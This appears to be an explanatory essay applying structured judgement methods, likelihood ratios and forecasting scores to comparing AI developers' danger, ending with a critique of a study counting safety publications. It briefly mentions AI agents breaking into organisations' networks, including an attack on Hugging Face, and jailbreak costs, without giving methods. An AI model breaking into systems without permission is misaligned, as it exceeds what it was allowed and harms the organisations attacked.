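Scoring traits separately helps guard against the halo effect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced this method in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been forming a general opinion of each recruit, which was a poor predictor of who would do well. He had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the general opinion had. An intuitive rating made *after* scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

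Kahneman later adapted the method for business decisions with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. In their version, called the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a group chooses a few important questions in advance, has people answer each one with a score based on the facts and independent of the other answers, and discusses the decision as a whole only after all the scores are displayed.

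To compare developers this way, the engineer should assess each claim for both companies before moving on to the next claim. If she first reads everything about A, her opinion of its hacking tests will affect her view of its access rules. Having a different person score each claim would be better still.

Kahneman and colleagues also recommend scoring by comparison with known cases. "Strong safeguards" means different things to different people, and even one person may apply it differently to a company she likes. A comparison such as "harder to break than seven of the nine developers' models" is easier to check.

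The evidence for separate scores comes mostly from hiring, where dozens of studies have found that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. There is much less evidence for using separate scores in business strategy. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol was pleased with it, but according to the paper, "quantitative effects will take years to assess." An employer also finds out within months whether a recruit was good and can learn which traits to score, whereas nobody gets comparable feedback on which developer was more dangerous.

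They advise against fixed weights because executives dislike mechanical formulas and a good judge may notice how two factors interact. That approach can work for an executive choosing an investment, but a regulator who has to justify treating two companies differently has more reason to publish the weights, so that others can check whether different weights would have reversed the result.

### Working with someone who disagrees

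In an *adversarial collaboration*, a term Kahneman popularized, people who disagree design a test together. They agree beforehand on what each result would mean and publish the outcome jointly, sometimes with a neutral person to settle disputes. The engineer might work with someone who thinks company B is more dangerous. They would have to agree on the four claims and the numbers that count as support, so neither could later call the test unfair.

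In a 2025 exchange, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. This gave readers two views, but a full adversarial collaboration would have needed one set of tests that both companies had accepted as fair in advance.

The method doesn't reliably lead people to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it with 22 people who disagreed about AI and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other's estimate, and the researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap.

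If two people agree on every near-term fact about A and B and still disagree about the danger, they should stop arguing about system cards and discuss whatever general view of AI divides them. The collaboration is slow and requires an opponent who is willing to be shown wrong in public. Employees of competing companies may not have their employers' permission to take part.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

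Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain recommend *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which a former CIA officer, Richards Heuer, designed to counter the tendency to favour a first guess. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates in each cell how well the evidence fits the explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative ratings in each column and chooses the explanation whose total is closest to zero.

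Ignoring the positive ratings can put a poorly supported explanation ahead of a well supported one. Suppose "A is more dangerous" gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 on five pieces of evidence, while "B is more dangerous" gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Four of the five pieces strongly fit the first explanation, and only one weakly fits the second. ACH still ranks the second higher, because its negative ratings total −1, compared with −2 for the first.

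*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps in practice. Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained man in an invented case belonged to each of four tribes. They were told how common each tribe was, 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. Half the analysts had just learned ACH and had to use it, while the rest could work as they liked.

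The ACH group's estimates were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been wrong by an average of 33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which facts were informative, but this didn't make their estimates more accurate.

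This trial has two limitations. The researchers calculated the right answer by assuming that the 12 facts were independent, which the case didn't state. The groups also worked more similarly than intended. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, found from the analysts' notes that about 80% of the group without ACH had drawn up a similar table anyway, while most of the ACH group had counted supporting evidence despite instructions not to. So the trial is weak evidence on whether a table helps, and it gives no reason to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. In a trial with 191 law students, Maegherman and colleagues also found that ACH made no difference to how likely the students thought a suspect was to be guilty.

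Simple arithmetic improved the analysts' accuracy more than the method did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. When they also averaged the answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell by 61% in total, from 23 points to 9. Much of the gain from averaging came from smoothing out random scatter, but averaging also improved the group's ranking of the four tribes. Averaging just two or three people's answers gave most of the benefit.

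The engineer can copy both adjustments. If she gives 60% to "A is more dangerous", 40% to "B is more dangerous" and 30% to "about the same", her total is 130%. She can take ten points off each to get 50%, 30% and 20%. She can then ask two colleagues to make their own estimates without seeing hers, and average the three sets of estimates.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

ACH involves checking whether evidence fits an explanation, but evidence that fits two explanations equally well doesn't help us choose between them. A *likelihood ratio* avoids this problem because it is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a late system card would appear in 50% of cases where A is the more dangerous company and 40% of cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 50 / 40 = 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is irrelevant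 to the claim, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

To update a belief, multiply the odds by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the engineer starts with even odds, one item with a ratio of 1.25 raises her probability that A is more dangerous from 50% to 56%. Five such items, if independent, multiply the odds by 1.25⁵, or about 3.05, which raises it to 75%. That gives her moderate reason to think A is more dangerous, but she should expect to be wrong about one time in four.

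People who dislike A may treat each of those items as far more damning than it is. If the engineer judges each ratio to be 4, five items multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, and she ends up over 99.9% sure. She can become this sure without being told anything false, because multiplying the ratios compounds the modest error in each one.

| Evidence against A | Total ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
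|---|---|---|
| Five independent items, 1.25 each | 3.05 | 75% |
| The same five, misjudged at 4 each | 1,024 | Over 99.9% |
| Five reports of one event, worth 1.25 in all | 1.25 | 56% |

The last row shows how easy it is to count repeated news coverage as new evidence. Once an engineer has read that A's agents broke into a company, a second article about the break-in adds almost no evidence, because newspapers would repeat the story whether or not A was the more dangerous company. The second article's ratio, *given the first*, is therefore close to 1. If she counts five articles as five separate items, she reaches 75% when the evidence supports only 56%.

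The attack on Hugging Face led to hundreds of articles, a technical report, an independent investigation and a lawsuit. They all concern the same attack, but some add new facts, such as the OpenAI staff's decision to carry on after an alarm. An article that only repeated the number of agents involved added no evidence.

The method's weakness is that nobody knows the true ratios, because there is no set of past developers from which to count how often the dangerous ones published late. The engineer can use a range instead. If each of the five items could have a ratio anywhere from 1.1 to 1.5, her final belief should be between 62% and 88%, a wide range that fairly reflects what she knows.

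### Combining the scores

The engineer can now finish her comparison. She decides on each likelihood ratio before moving to the next claim. The findings here are invented.

| Claim | Finding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A's model is better at hacking | A's broke into eight networks, B's into five | 2.0 |
| A's safeguards are easier to break | A jailbreak costs $4,000 for A and $900 for B | 0.4 |
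| A lets more strangers in | The two companies have the same rules | 1.0 |
| A is slower to act on warnings | One known case at A, none at B | Not scored |

The product is 2.0 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.8. Starting from even odds, that gives a 44% chance that A is the more dangerous company for this kind of attack, which is too close to even to justify the original strong feeling.

She left the last claim unscored because she had required three cases from each company and did not have them. Without that rule, she might have counted A's one slow response against it and taken the lack of reports about B as a good sign.

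She also started from 50% rather than from the strength of her original feeling. If she had started at 80% because of the news about A and then treated that news as evidence, she would have counted it twice. Someone with separate grounds for suspicion, such as years of work at A, could reasonably start above 50%.

The result depends mainly on the jailbreak costs. If she gave that finding a ratio of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the total would be 1.4 and her belief would be 58%. So she should next check how FAR.AI measured those costs rather than consider a fifth claim. She should also ask whether the first two findings are linked, because a company whose model is better at hacking may have built stronger safeguards in response.

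### Turning a judgement into forecasts

A belief that A is more dangerous should lead someone to expect different things from A and B. If it doesn't, it is hard to say what the belief amounts to. The engineer can write down probabilities for events that will soon be settled, and ask the same questions about both companies:

- Will the developer publish a system card on or before the day it releases its next flagship model?
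- On 30 June 2027, will FAR.AI's leaderboard show a universal jailbreak costing under $1,000 for the developer's newest listed model?
- By the end of 2027, will somebody outside the developer be the first to reveal that its agents got into another organisation's systems without permission?

Each question has a date and a source that could settle it. "Will A behave responsibly?" has neither.

The *Brier rule*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, scores the answers. In its simplest form, the score for one forecast is

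(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The rule rewards honest forecasts. Suppose the engineer thinks an event is 70% likely. If she writes 70%, she can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she writes 100%, she can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

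Say she gives A a 60% chance of publishing its system card on time and B a 95% chance, and both companies publish on time. She scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 for A and (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 for B, an average of about 0.08. A colleague who gave both companies 80% scores 0.04 for each. His average is lower, so he did better, even though he didn't distinguish between the companies.

One question proves very little, since A might have been late and her forecast would have looked right. Suppose she answers 20 such questions about A, gives a 60% chance of good conduct each time, and A behaves well in 16 of them. If her forecasts were right and the events were independent, A would behave well in at least 16 only about 5% of the time. If she also predicts B accurately, this suggests that she is too hard on A in particular, because general pessimism would have made her underestimate B too.

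Forecasting works worst for disasters, the events that matter most, because they are rare. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 0.5% chance. The first would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a disaster, and the second a 90% chance. A 20-year record without a disaster would therefore favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Forecasters have to use smaller, more frequent events, such as late system cards and easy jailbreaks, and then argue separately that these are related to the risk of disaster.

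### A real test of a reputation

People Lennart Finke knew generally thought that Anthropic devoted more of its effort to making AI go well than OpenAI or Google DeepMind did, and that those two were about equal. He tested this belief with a narrower measure, counting publications to find what share of each company's published research is about safety.

He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. He gave the titles to a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, which estimated the probabilities that each was about safety, about capabilities or about something else. He counted a title as safety research if the safety probability rounded up to 1, then fitted a curve for each company to show how safety research's share of its titles changed over time.

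Anthropic's share had fallen steadily, which surprised Finke most. OpenAI's share was rising and looked much better than the company's reputation, and Google DeepMind's was improving slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only on recent publications might rank them equal.

Finke described his study as an accurate measurement of something only doubtfully connected to what he wanted to know. He counted a short post and a year's work as one item each. Companies feature a post on their front page and add a paper to an index for different reasons, so he warned against reading much into the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two. OpenAI also seemed to have a higher bar for publishing a post than Anthropic did. Even with fairly lenient confidence intervals, the companies'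 ranges overlapped or nearly did. Finke thought the AI Safety Index was a much better version of what he had attempted.

Readers then found a more serious problem. Finke's program seemed to have missed the separate alignment site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. One reader listed 15 missing items, including Anthropic's half of the 2025 exchange of tests with OpenAI, and said there were many others.

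Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of Anthropic's 86 posts were about safety, a share of 35%. Adding 15 missed safety posts would raise the share to 45 out of 101, or 45%. The omission could also have produced the downward trend by itself, if Anthropic had gradually moved its safety posts to the other site. Suppose the trend had an 80% chance of appearing if Anthropic's real share had fallen and a 60% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.33, so someone who was 50% confident that the share had fallen should become 57% confident after seeing the trend.

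Other readers doubted that any count of publications could answer the question. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. All three companies leave most of their research on making models more capable unpublished. One reader argued that the right measure is the share of work on the most advanced language models that goes to safety, and nobody can calculate that from public data.

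Finke followed the six steps in stating a checkable claim and using the same classifier for every title, but departed from them by gathering different kinds of evidence about different companies. He published his code and, when a reader asked, the model's classification of each title, so anyone can add the missing posts and rerun the count. Finke said he would probably do this himself.
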